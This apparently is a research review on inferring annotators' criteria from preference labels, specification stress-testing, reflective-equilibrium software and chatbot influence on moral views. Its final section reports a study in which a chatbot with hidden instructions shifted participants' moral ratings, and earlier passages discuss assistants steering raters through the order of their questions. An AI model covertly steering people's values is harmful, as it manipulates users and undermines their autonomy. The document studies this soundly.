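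Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The weighted sums correctly predicted more than 80% of held-out labels for three of the five raters on one dataset, and 74–79% on another. Overall accuracy can hide poor detection of unsafe texts. For one rater, the list of rules matched the rater's labels on 73% of texts but caught only 47% of those the rater had called unsafe.

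The researchers also tried to recover differences they created themselves. They told one copy of GPT-4o, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe, and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's fitted model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

A harder test is whether a concept influences the rater or only occurs alongside something else that does. GPT-4o made small edits to texts that a rater had labelled unsafe, so that the fitted model would classify them as safe, and the rater labelled them again. The rater and its fitted model agreed on most of the edited texts. However, GPT-4o sometimes just added a disclaimer, and the new label is then weak evidence about the original concept. A human rater would also have to do this extra labelling and might remember the first version.

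### A misread instruction or a different value

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people. In the DICES dataset, 123 raters judged a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations, and safety experts supplied reference labels. Users in DICES often try to provoke the chatbot, so a conversation can be ugly even when the reply is harmless. The researchers therefore added concepts that record who did what, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question". They looked for rules that fitted a rater's labels but not the experts'.

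Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user was harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misread instruction, since these raters seem to have judged the whole conversation rather than just the reply. Other raters judged the reply but objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe. The researchers attribute these disagreements to the policy, which doesn't make clear whether changing the subject is enough.

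To look for differences in values, they fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. One rule, found for Millennials but not for older raters, flagged kind replies that changed the subject after a false claim. In the example, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and then asks about Mount Everest. A rule for college-educated raters combines four conditions, with a single conversation about tea for a cough as its example, and may be so specific that it describes that case better than it describes a value.

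The fitted rules show what raters disagree about, but the researchers infer why. A rater who flags conversations with offensive users may have understood the task and think a friendly reply to a racist is itself harmful. The developer could read her the instruction again and ask her to relabel a few of these conversations. Her labels should change if she had misread it, but most should stay the same if she holds a different view. Oesterling and colleagues leave this kind of follow-up to future work.

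### Describing a whole dataset

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) summarize a set of choices as a short list of principles, or "constitution". A language model reads each pair of answers and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to every pair, and the researchers keep the principles with the most correct predictions minus incorrect ones. Finally, they give the list to a model and count how many of the original choices it reproduces.

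A model that already shares the raters' tastes could reproduce many of their choices without a list of their criteria. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list derived from 65 other reversed choices. When the list was derived from 324 choices, GPT-4o agreed with 34% without it and 61% with it.

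The method can rank a weak but widespread tendency above a stronger but less common one. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and matched people's choices in 57% of those. A preference for numbered lists applied to 46% of pairs and matched people's choices in 62% of those. Per 100 pairs, the length principle gives about 14 more matches than mismatches, and the list principle about 11.

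Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns before asking a model to name them. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses data using only a few features at a time, describes each difference with about four of 32 features. GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs where that feature is strong. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

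Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose the unsafe alternative.

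The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. The researchers overruled the people who had made the choices without asking them to reconsider, so this was not reconciliation.

### When length predicts the choices

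Suppose a rater tells a developer that length doesn't matter to her, but she picks the longer answer in 124 of 200 comparisons. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A tool reports that she prefers longer answers. Before she accepts this, she should check what else differed between the answers. This table shows two raters with the same total.

| Number of times the rater picked the longer answer | Longer answer more complete (100 pairs) | Equally complete (60 pairs) | Shorter answer more complete (40 pairs) | All 200 |
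|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | 4 | 124 |
| Beth | 62 | 37 | 25 | 124 |

Ana was right about herself. When the answers are equally complete, she picks the longer one half the time, and when the shorter one is more complete, she nearly always picks it. Length predicts her choices only because longer answers tended to be more complete. Beth picks the longer answer about 62% of the time whichever answer is more complete, so her labels seem to conflict with what she said.

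Even in Beth's case, length may stand in for something the developer hasn't measured, such as a friendlier tone. The developer could pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether she starts to prefer them. If she does, length influences her, but it need not be her reason. She may have been looking for thoroughness and mistaken length for a sign of it. Once she sees this, she can relabel the answers she misjudged, or she may decide that beginners need longer explanations and correct her claim that length doesn't matter.

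Beth may also have had no preference in many of these comparisons and picked the longer answer because she had to pick one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that allowing neutral answers can greatly change how well language models' stated values match their choices. When one model could answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about its values, the correlation between its stated values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A "no preference" button might likewise remove much of Beth's apparent conflict.

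Real datasets contain similar misleading patterns. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues think the raters disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

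Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. Their method found a preference for verbose answers in one dataset, but they doubt that raters consciously followed it. A developer may want to remove such a pattern from the data whatever caused it, but telling a rater that it was her reason would claim more than the labels can show.

### Showing people their inferred criteria

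*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is the closest test of what people do with such a description. In the study, 450 people judged everyday moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. A language model had already identified ten scales for each task, such as privacy and tradition for the dilemmas, and suspense and humour for the films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied, for example that they loved a certain quality in films. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength.

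The researchers fitted one model to each person's choices alone and another to the choices and edits together. They compared how well the models predicted choices left out of the fitting. Participants also compared the two models' summaries of their preferences. In the last column, a positive number means participants preferred the summary that used their edits.

| Subject | Kind of edit | Change in accuracy from using edits | Average preference for the summary with edits |
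|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Change strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films | Change strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The 0.7-point fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement, and people still clearly preferred the summary. Someone who has just removed "loves suspense" will probably like a summary that leaves it out, so her approval is weak evidence that the summary describes her choices. The researchers also retuned the models before measuring accuracy, while participants had judged summaries made with the original settings.

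Better prediction isn't always the right goal either. If Beth learns that length has been swaying her and rejects it as a criterion, a description of the standard she now endorses should predict her old labels less well. A developer who tested her correction against those labels would wrongly conclude that it was a mistake. It is better to test the correction against labels she gives later, preferably without the tool.

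Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't ask people to state their criteria first, and didn't point out a conflict or invite them to revise earlier choices. Oesterling, Findeis, Movva and their respective colleagues didn't show raters the criteria inferred from their own labels. So how raters reconcile a recovered criterion with the one they thought they were using remains untested.

### The describing model's vocabulary

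When people accept or reject an inferred criterion, they are also responding to its wording. The principle about answers that are "overly lengthy" applied to nearly every pair in Chatbot Arena, so the model must have applied it as if it meant little more than "longer". A rater would probably deny preferring overly lengthy answers but agree that she prefers thorough ones, even though the same labels could support either description.

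A broad description can also seem to fit when it shouldn't. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down why they chose an answer, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare these reasons with the features in each pair. The model matched at least one of the four active features to the reason 60.4% of the time, but it still found a match 33.3% of the time when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. A rater who applies a similarly loose standard may accept a criterion that had nothing to do with her choice.

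The descriptions available to people can also influence their judgments. Participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments completed five practice trials, which taught them the model's scales and gave feedback on whether they had applied the scales correctly, before editing statements about those scales. Someone who sided with a friend in a dilemma out of gratitude might accept "social harmony" because it was the closest description on the screen. After seeing it several times, she might start to judge new dilemmas by it. The description would then be more accurate because she had changed, which is a form of steering if nobody gave her a reason to care more about harmony.

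Chatbot answers may be especially hard to describe with scales. The ten scales for dilemmas captured about 15% of the measured variation between options, while 15 scales for chatbot answers, including clarity and depth, captured only 6%. Much of the remaining variation may be unrelated to anyone's preferences, but the scales could still miss many criteria.

A rater could describe her criterion before she sees the model's version. The tool could then show her the pairs of answers behind its inference and let her rename or reject it. As a check, the tool could also show her a few criteria that her labels don't support. If she accepts those as often as the inferred ones, her agreement is little evidence that the inferred ones are right. Oesterling and colleagues also suggest letting raters propose concepts while they work.

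### Searching a specification for conflict

A *specification* is a set of written rules for how a model should behave, which people also use to judge its outputs. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in these rules by generating requests that force a choice between two values. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, and had language models write requests for which no response could fully satisfy both values. In one, a user who will address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will halve costs. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving good business advice.

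Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger result. For five models, scores of 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1 give a standard deviation of about 2.4, well above the researchers' threshold of 1.5, while scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 give about 0.5.

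Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged each answer, including o3, which was also one of the five tested. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. If the rules are clear and the five models give very different answers, at least one would probably comply. When all five fail, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules.

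All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The rate was 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement and more than 13 times higher, at 9.7%, in those with the most. Even in the scenarios with the most disagreement, at least one answer passed about nine times out of ten. Disagreement among models is therefore useful for deciding where to look for faulty rules, but it doesn't prove that the rules are faulty.

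The rates also depend on the judges, and any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models failed in 49.4% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7%. The method can also miss faults when models behave alike. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think refusing follows the specification's rules on accuracy but breaks its rule about presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

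One contradiction they found concerns requests for information that could help legitimate research or cause harm. Answering may break the safety restrictions, while refusing may break the instruction to "assume best intentions". Defining the terms more carefully won't resolve this unless whoever writes the rules also decides which rule takes priority.

A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge, o3, rated the response compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the rule on factual accuracy because it deliberately left out established science. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence on whether the rule covers omissions.

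### Discretion when rules conflict

If the people who write the principles don't resolve a conflict between them, each rater has to do it herself. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom *discretion*. In one of their examples, a user asks what to do about a headache. "Take an aspirin" better satisfies the principle of being helpful, while "See a doctor" better satisfies the principle of referring people to experts. Whichever answer a rater chooses, she puts one principle above the other, but her label doesn't record whether she noticed the conflict.

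To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair, if either, better followed each principle. They call it consensus when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, and indifference when no principle favours either.

| Dataset | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference | Raters went against a consensus |
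|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 28.9% of the time |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 14.4% of the time |

The principles gave a clear answer for only about half of the pairs in one dataset and fewer in the other. Adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create more conflicts.

Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when a rater goes against a consensus among the principles. That is too harsh, because they chose the principles after the raters had made their choices and relied on GPT-4o to apply them. The rater may have made a mistake, GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers, or the rater may have used a good criterion that isn't on the list. These pairs of answers would be worth showing to raters because the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

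The conflicts can also reveal an unwritten ranking of the written rules. For whole datasets, Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each principle when it conflicted with another, then gave every principle a priority score, as the Bradley–Terry model does for answers. Ranking the principles for a single rater would be harder, since 1,000 labels would include only about 150 conflicts, while 21 principles form 210 possible pairs.

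Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Buyl and colleagues showed raters these conflicts, so nobody knows whether raters would change their labels, ask for clearer rules or carry on as before. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often changed their choices to fit a rule, but they had picked the rules themselves and could drop them, which a rater working from a company's policy usually can't do. If a tool shows her only that recommending aspirin broke the rule about referring people to experts, she may switch to the other answer without realizing that it is less helpful. The tool should show her both the referral rule and the helpfulness rule, and send the conflict to whoever has the authority to change them.

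## Software for reflective equilibrium

If a rater may change her rules as well as her labels, she can resolve a conflict between them by revising either. Philosophers call the agreement she is aiming for *reflective equilibrium*, and they use the same name for the method of reaching it. Some researchers have turned the method into a computer model, and others have built or proposed tools that resemble parts of it.

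### Judgments, principles and background theories

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and applied it to ethics. In Rawls's version, a person starts from her *considered judgments*, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she holds less firmly, and continues until her principles and judgments agree.

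*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. It may seem plausible that whatever the majority wants is just, but this principle conflicts with the judgment that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience. Rawls kept the judgment and revised the principle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person using the *narrow* version of the method fits principles to her initial judgments and may make only minor changes to those judgments. In the *wide* version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. For instance, if psychologists find that people judge the same act differently when its description changes, she has a reason to distrust some of her own judgments.

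Daniels added that a background theory needs some support of its own. Suppose a rater holds the principle that longer answers are better and defends it with the theory that users learn more from them. If her only evidence for the theory is that longer answers seem better to her, the theory gives the principle no additional support.

### The formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a computer model of the narrow version. It works with a fixed list of sentences and fixed logical relations between them. The sentences a person accepts are her *commitments*, and her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. The model gives her three aims:

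- *Account*: the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.
- *Systematicity*: a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness*: her commitments stay close to those she started with.

A weighted sum combines the three into one score:

$$Z = \alpha_A\left[1-\left(\frac{D_A}{N}\right)^2\right] + \alpha_S\left[1-\left(\frac{p-1}{m}\right)^2\right] + \alpha_F\left[1-\left(\frac{D_F}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

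Here $N$ is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. $D_A$ measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. It goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she has no view on. The theory has $p$ principles and implies $m$ sentences, including the principles. $D_F$ is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed, so adding new ones doesn't increase it. The three weights add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues mostly use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

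The model then alternates between two steps. It holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them and otherwise picks at random. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because every change raises the score and there are finitely many combinations.

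The process does not always stop at the best available result. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% reached the highest possible score, and in 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. A *full* equilibrium also requires the theory to imply exactly the person's commitments, and only 75% and 65% of those best-scoring results, respectively, met this condition. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tests the model over a much wider range of settings and finds that its behaviour depends heavily on the weights.

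### One rater, two end states

A test case from Beisbart and colleagues shows how much small choices can matter. The medical content below is invented, but the logical structure is theirs. A rater judges a chatbot's answers to patients and considers two principles. *Candour* requires the chatbot to give every relevant fact, and *Protection* requires it to spare the patient harm and distress. The rater cannot consistently accept both.

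| What the answer does | Her starting view | Candour implies | Protection implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the study behind a statistic | Right | Right | – |
| States survival odds when a patient asks | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Warns about a dangerous drug combination | Right | Right | Right |
| Leaves out a frightening but very rare side effect | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Opens with a word of sympathy | Right | – | Right |

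Neither principle fits all five judgments. The best theory the model can find at first has two parts, either Protection plus a separate principle about naming studies, or Candour plus a separate principle about sympathy. Both score 0.970, so the model picks one at random. In the published run it picked the equivalent of Protection, and then made these changes:

1. It reversed her view on survival odds, as Protection requires, and added Protection itself to her commitments. The score rose to 0.987.
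2. It dropped the separate principle about naming studies, because one principle is simpler than two (0.991).
3. It dropped her judgment that answers should name their studies, because her theory no longer implied it (0.992).

She ends with one principle that implies exactly what she believes, but she has lost two of her five starting judgments. The final score is $0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 \times [1-(2/7)^2]$, or 0.992. If the random choice had gone the other way, she would have reversed her view on the side effect, dropped her view on sympathy, and ended with Candour and the same score.

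The tie would have broken in favour of Candour if she had thought from the beginning that leaving out the side effect was wrong. The result also depends on the weights. If 0.05 is moved from systematicity to faithfulness, she keeps the judgment about naming studies, because keeping it then scores 0.990 and dropping it scores 0.988.

Suppose an assistant asks her one question before the calculation begins. If it asks whether leaving out the side effect is right, and she decides that it isn't, she ends with Candour. If it asks about the survival odds instead, and she changes her mind about those, she ends with Protection. Both end states have the same score when measured from her original judgments, so nobody could tell from the result that it depended on which question the assistant asked.

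### Simulating a person and helping one

In this model the computer does all the revising. A later project rewrote it in Python to test whether philosophers' hopes and fears about the method are justified, according to the project's website, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Helping a rater think is a different task. The model is given what a rater would find hardest to work out, such as which principles are worth considering and what they imply about a particular answer. It also compares every possible set of commitments (2,187 for seven sentences and about 3.5 billion for 20), whereas a person revises one or two judgments at a time.

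More seriously, the model treats all commitments as equally firm, although the method requires a person to give up the less secure of two that conflict. Beisbart and colleagues note that they could add weights for firmness. A tool for raters would have to ask them how sure they are of each judgment.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a tool that real people used. They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The process had four steps:

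1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply. If she offered a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself or about people she admired.
2. It turned her answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to, which she could edit.
3. It wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
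4. When a majority agreed, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. Together the arrows form a *moral graph*.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. In one part of the graph, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value.

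Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a values card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Participants who had considered or had an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without deciding in advance who the experts are, though the evidence is only one value on one question.

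These are mostly measures of satisfaction. The stories are also a weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a participant who agreed may have been responding to the story rather than to the change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to also write a story presenting the reverse of each change as a gain in wisdom, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck paired every axiom with its opposite, and see how many people agree with both.

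The graph contained only one small cycle, but this is limited evidence of coherence because the graph orders at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of values. GPT-4 proposed the changes people voted on, so the consistency may come partly from the model. The graph also combines the values of different people. Participants didn't revise their earlier judgments about cases, so the tool covers only part of what Rawls described.

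### Coherence inside a language model

Brophy would apply the wide version to training language models. In *constitutional AI*, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy objects that the answers don't change the principles in turn. Developers can rewrite the list before they train the next model, but someone has to decide whether a bad answer shows a fault in the model or in the principles. Brophy wants a regular procedure for that decision. Raters could supply some of the evidence, for instance by repeatedly rejecting answers that follow a rule to the letter.

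Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect reflective equilibrium to a puzzling result, that models can become more accurate without being told any right answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how probable the model finds them all together:

$$\text{coherence} = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

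To raise it, their algorithm repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given the model's answers to all the others.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a drug is safe in pregnancy. It gives a 95% chance that doctors prescribe the drug to pregnant patients if it is safe, and a 10% chance if it is unsafe. The probability that the drug is both safe and prescribed is then 57%, and the probability that it is neither is 36%. The mixed answers are much less likely, at 3% for safe but not prescribed and 4% for unsafe but prescribed. Coherence counts against the mixed answers, but the preference for two yeses over two noes comes mostly from the initial 60%. If the drug is actually unsafe, the most coherent pair of answers is wrong about its safety and probably wrong about whether doctors prescribe it.

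Qiu and colleagues' theorem has the same dependence. Their lower bound on accuracy is best when the model's starting probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, because it has learned from so much text. So the method works when the model has already learned a good deal about the subject. Similarly, a rater who makes her own judgments more coherent benefits when she already knows a good deal about it.

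### Coherent prejudice

Critics of reflective equilibrium have made this point since the 1970s. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold most strongly at the start are the most credible. If they aren't, the method may produce only a consistent set of prejudices. For instance, a rater might consistently mark down answers written in a regional dialect. Narrow software would find a principle that fits her labels, such as "prefer standard grammar", and help her apply it to new cases.

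Rawls tried to exclude bad judgments at the start by discarding those a person makes hesitantly, but this can backfire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right views who is somewhat drawn to the idea of equality but has little confidence in it. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the one that might have corrected the others. Software should therefore record a rater's doubts instead of filtering them out.

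Wide reflective equilibrium handles this objection better, because outside evidence can upset a consistent set of judgments. A study showing that answers in dialect are as accurate as the rest would give the rater a reason to reconsider. That helps only if she sees the study and gives it some weight, and if she uses an assistant, the assistant decides which studies to show her.

T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, replies that we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that her principles are justified, and we can still ask where she went wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to think, but it doesn't assure a developer that a rater in equilibrium will produce better labels than she did before.

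### More than one equilibrium

Rawls acknowledged that even one person may not have a unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which principles she settles on. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) studied this with simulated agents that consider one case at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of an ideal case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the ideal and still pass.

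Suppose a rater's ideal answer is friendly, clear, sourced and long, and she approves any answer that differs in at most one of these respects. She then sees one that is unfriendly, clear, sourced and short, and it seems good to her. She could ignore that impression, come back to the case later or allow more differences from her ideal. She could also change one feature of the ideal, making it either unfriendly or short. These two changes are equally small, and either would lead her to approve this answer, but the resulting rules give different verdicts on six of the 16 possible kinds of answer.

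In the simulations, ten agents made such choices separately. When they started from different rules, they reached almost as many equilibria as there were agents. Even agents with the same starting rule and the same intuitions often diverged, and they diverged more when they saw the cases in different orders. Having more intuitions also increased the divergence, because each one gave the agents another occasion to change the rule.

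The simulation probably exaggerates how much order matters because its agents, unlike people, could never reconsider a case once they had accepted or rejected it. But experiments have found order effects in people too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, someone can save five people by pushing a man to his death, and in the other, by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. The philosophers later said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Seeing the pushing case first made them less likely to endorse this general principle, with 46% doing so, compared with 62% of those who had seen it second.

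Thinking longer may not help. In the follow-up study *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but the order effects were no smaller.

Scanlon answers that two equilibria may be equally justified. If so, a rater who reaches either one has made no mistake. The developer still has a problem, because the reward model will learn from whichever equilibrium the rater happened to reach.

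### Values that do not reduce to one principle

In the medical example, the rater's five starting judgments were consistent. She valued both candour and protection and treated neither as a rule without exceptions. The formal model dropped two of her judgments because a single principle is simpler, and a weight of 0.55 on systematicity was enough to outweigh keeping them. The only thing against naming studies was that her new principle didn't cover it. Software that copied this behaviour would not only remove inconsistencies but also press her to give up harmless judgments.

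Some philosophers doubt that moral values fit into a system of principles. If honesty and kindness both matter but can't be measured on a common scale, a person may have good reasons for each of her judgments even though no formula produces them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of reflective equilibrium that would suit such a person, in which her judgments have to agree with one another but need not follow from any principles. A tool could support this by pointing out contradictions without objecting to judgments that merely don't fit a principle.

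Klingefjord and colleagues take a middle position. They think many conflicts between values disappear once people say which situation each value applies to, and that a new value that balances the two can resolve others. When neither happened, about 4% of the time, they left the conflict out of the graph and made no recommendation. This rule is sensible, but the low figure doesn't show that plural values are rare. GPT-4 wrote the stories that persuaded people one value had incorporated another, and a different writer's stories might have left more conflicts unresolved.

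### Who chooses the next question

If the result depends on the path, an assistant that chooses the path has some control over the result. The earlier example of the three mortgage answers showed this for a single cycle of preferences. In reflective equilibrium the effect can build up, since a rater who has revised a principle will use the revised version to judge the next conflict. The assistant can also influence the result by leaving some conflicts out.

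An assistant that always questions the same judgment first can bias many raters in the same direction. Without an assistant, the order in which a rater comes across conflicts can influence her just as much, but that order varies by chance from rater to rater, so it doesn't consistently favour one conclusion. Suppose 1,000 raters all start with the five medical judgments, 60% of them reverse whichever judgment the assistant questions first, and the rest end up at Candour or Protection at random. If the assistant chooses its first question at random, about 500 will reach Candour. If it always asks about the side effect first, about 800 will, and a developer might take that majority for the raters' considered view.

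Putting the questions in random order would keep the order from pushing all raters the same way. Each rater's result would still be just as arbitrary, and random order wouldn't change how the assistant drew up the list. If eight of the ten conflicts on the list count against Protection and two count against Candour, a random order will start with a conflict that counts against Protection 80% of the time. Random order is more useful as a test. If raters who got different orders end up with different principles, the developer knows their answers were not settled.

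Several assistants with different blind spots could catch conflicts that one of them leaves out. If each of three assistants independently misses a conflict 30% of the time, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, the figure stays at 30%. Someone also has to merge their lists and decide which conflicts come first.

A visible record of revisions would let the rater see how she got to her current principles, go back to an earlier point and take the questions in another order. The record should include conflicts the assistant found but did not raise, or it would look complete when it wasn't. But seeing the path she took may not remove its influence on her judgments, given how little the philosophers gained from a pause to reflect.

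Beisbart and colleagues ask whether the process in the formal model should branch when it reaches a tie, instead of choosing at random. A tool could follow both branches and show the rater where each one leads and which of her judgments she would have to give up. She could then choose between Candour and Protection knowing that both were open to her, or decide that she wanted neither.

She might also notice that the list of principles was too short. The principle "Answer what the patient asks, and otherwise spare her distress" fits her views on both the survival odds and the side effect, so she would have to give up only her judgment about naming studies. Added to the model's list, it scores 0.998, against 0.994 for Candour or Protection. She gave up the other judgment only because nobody had offered her that principle. Changing the order of the questions would not have helped, so a tool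 should ask her to write her own principles before the assistant suggests any.

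## Conversations with chatbots that change people's views

A tool that helps a rater work out her principles has to talk with her, and that conversation can change her mind. On questions of fact, Jain and colleagues could measure over-reliance because they knew which of the assistant's verdicts were wrong. Researchers have no agreed answers to check against for a moral question, such as how wrong it is for a teacher to hit a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They can still measure how far people's views move, whether people move in whichever direction the chatbot argues, whether its reasons make a difference, and how long the change lasts. It is harder to judge whether the change reflects over-reliance, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

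### A chatbot with orders to change ratings

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight misdeeds from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After rating four of the misdeeds, participants discussed each with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each misdeed again after the conversation and two weeks later.

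| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues found no significant change in ratings between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, so their data show at most that the effect persisted over the two weeks. They write that the effect grew, but this was true only of the standardized effect sizes.

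Even the persistence of the effect is partly in doubt. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people rate something twice. The bottom row of the table can't show this drift because it averages high ratings, which would fall, with low ones, which would rise. The researchers split the control ratings into high and low. Neither half had moved immediately after the conversation, so drift does not explain the immediate change. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so some of the leniency seen at follow-up would probably have appeared without the chatbot.

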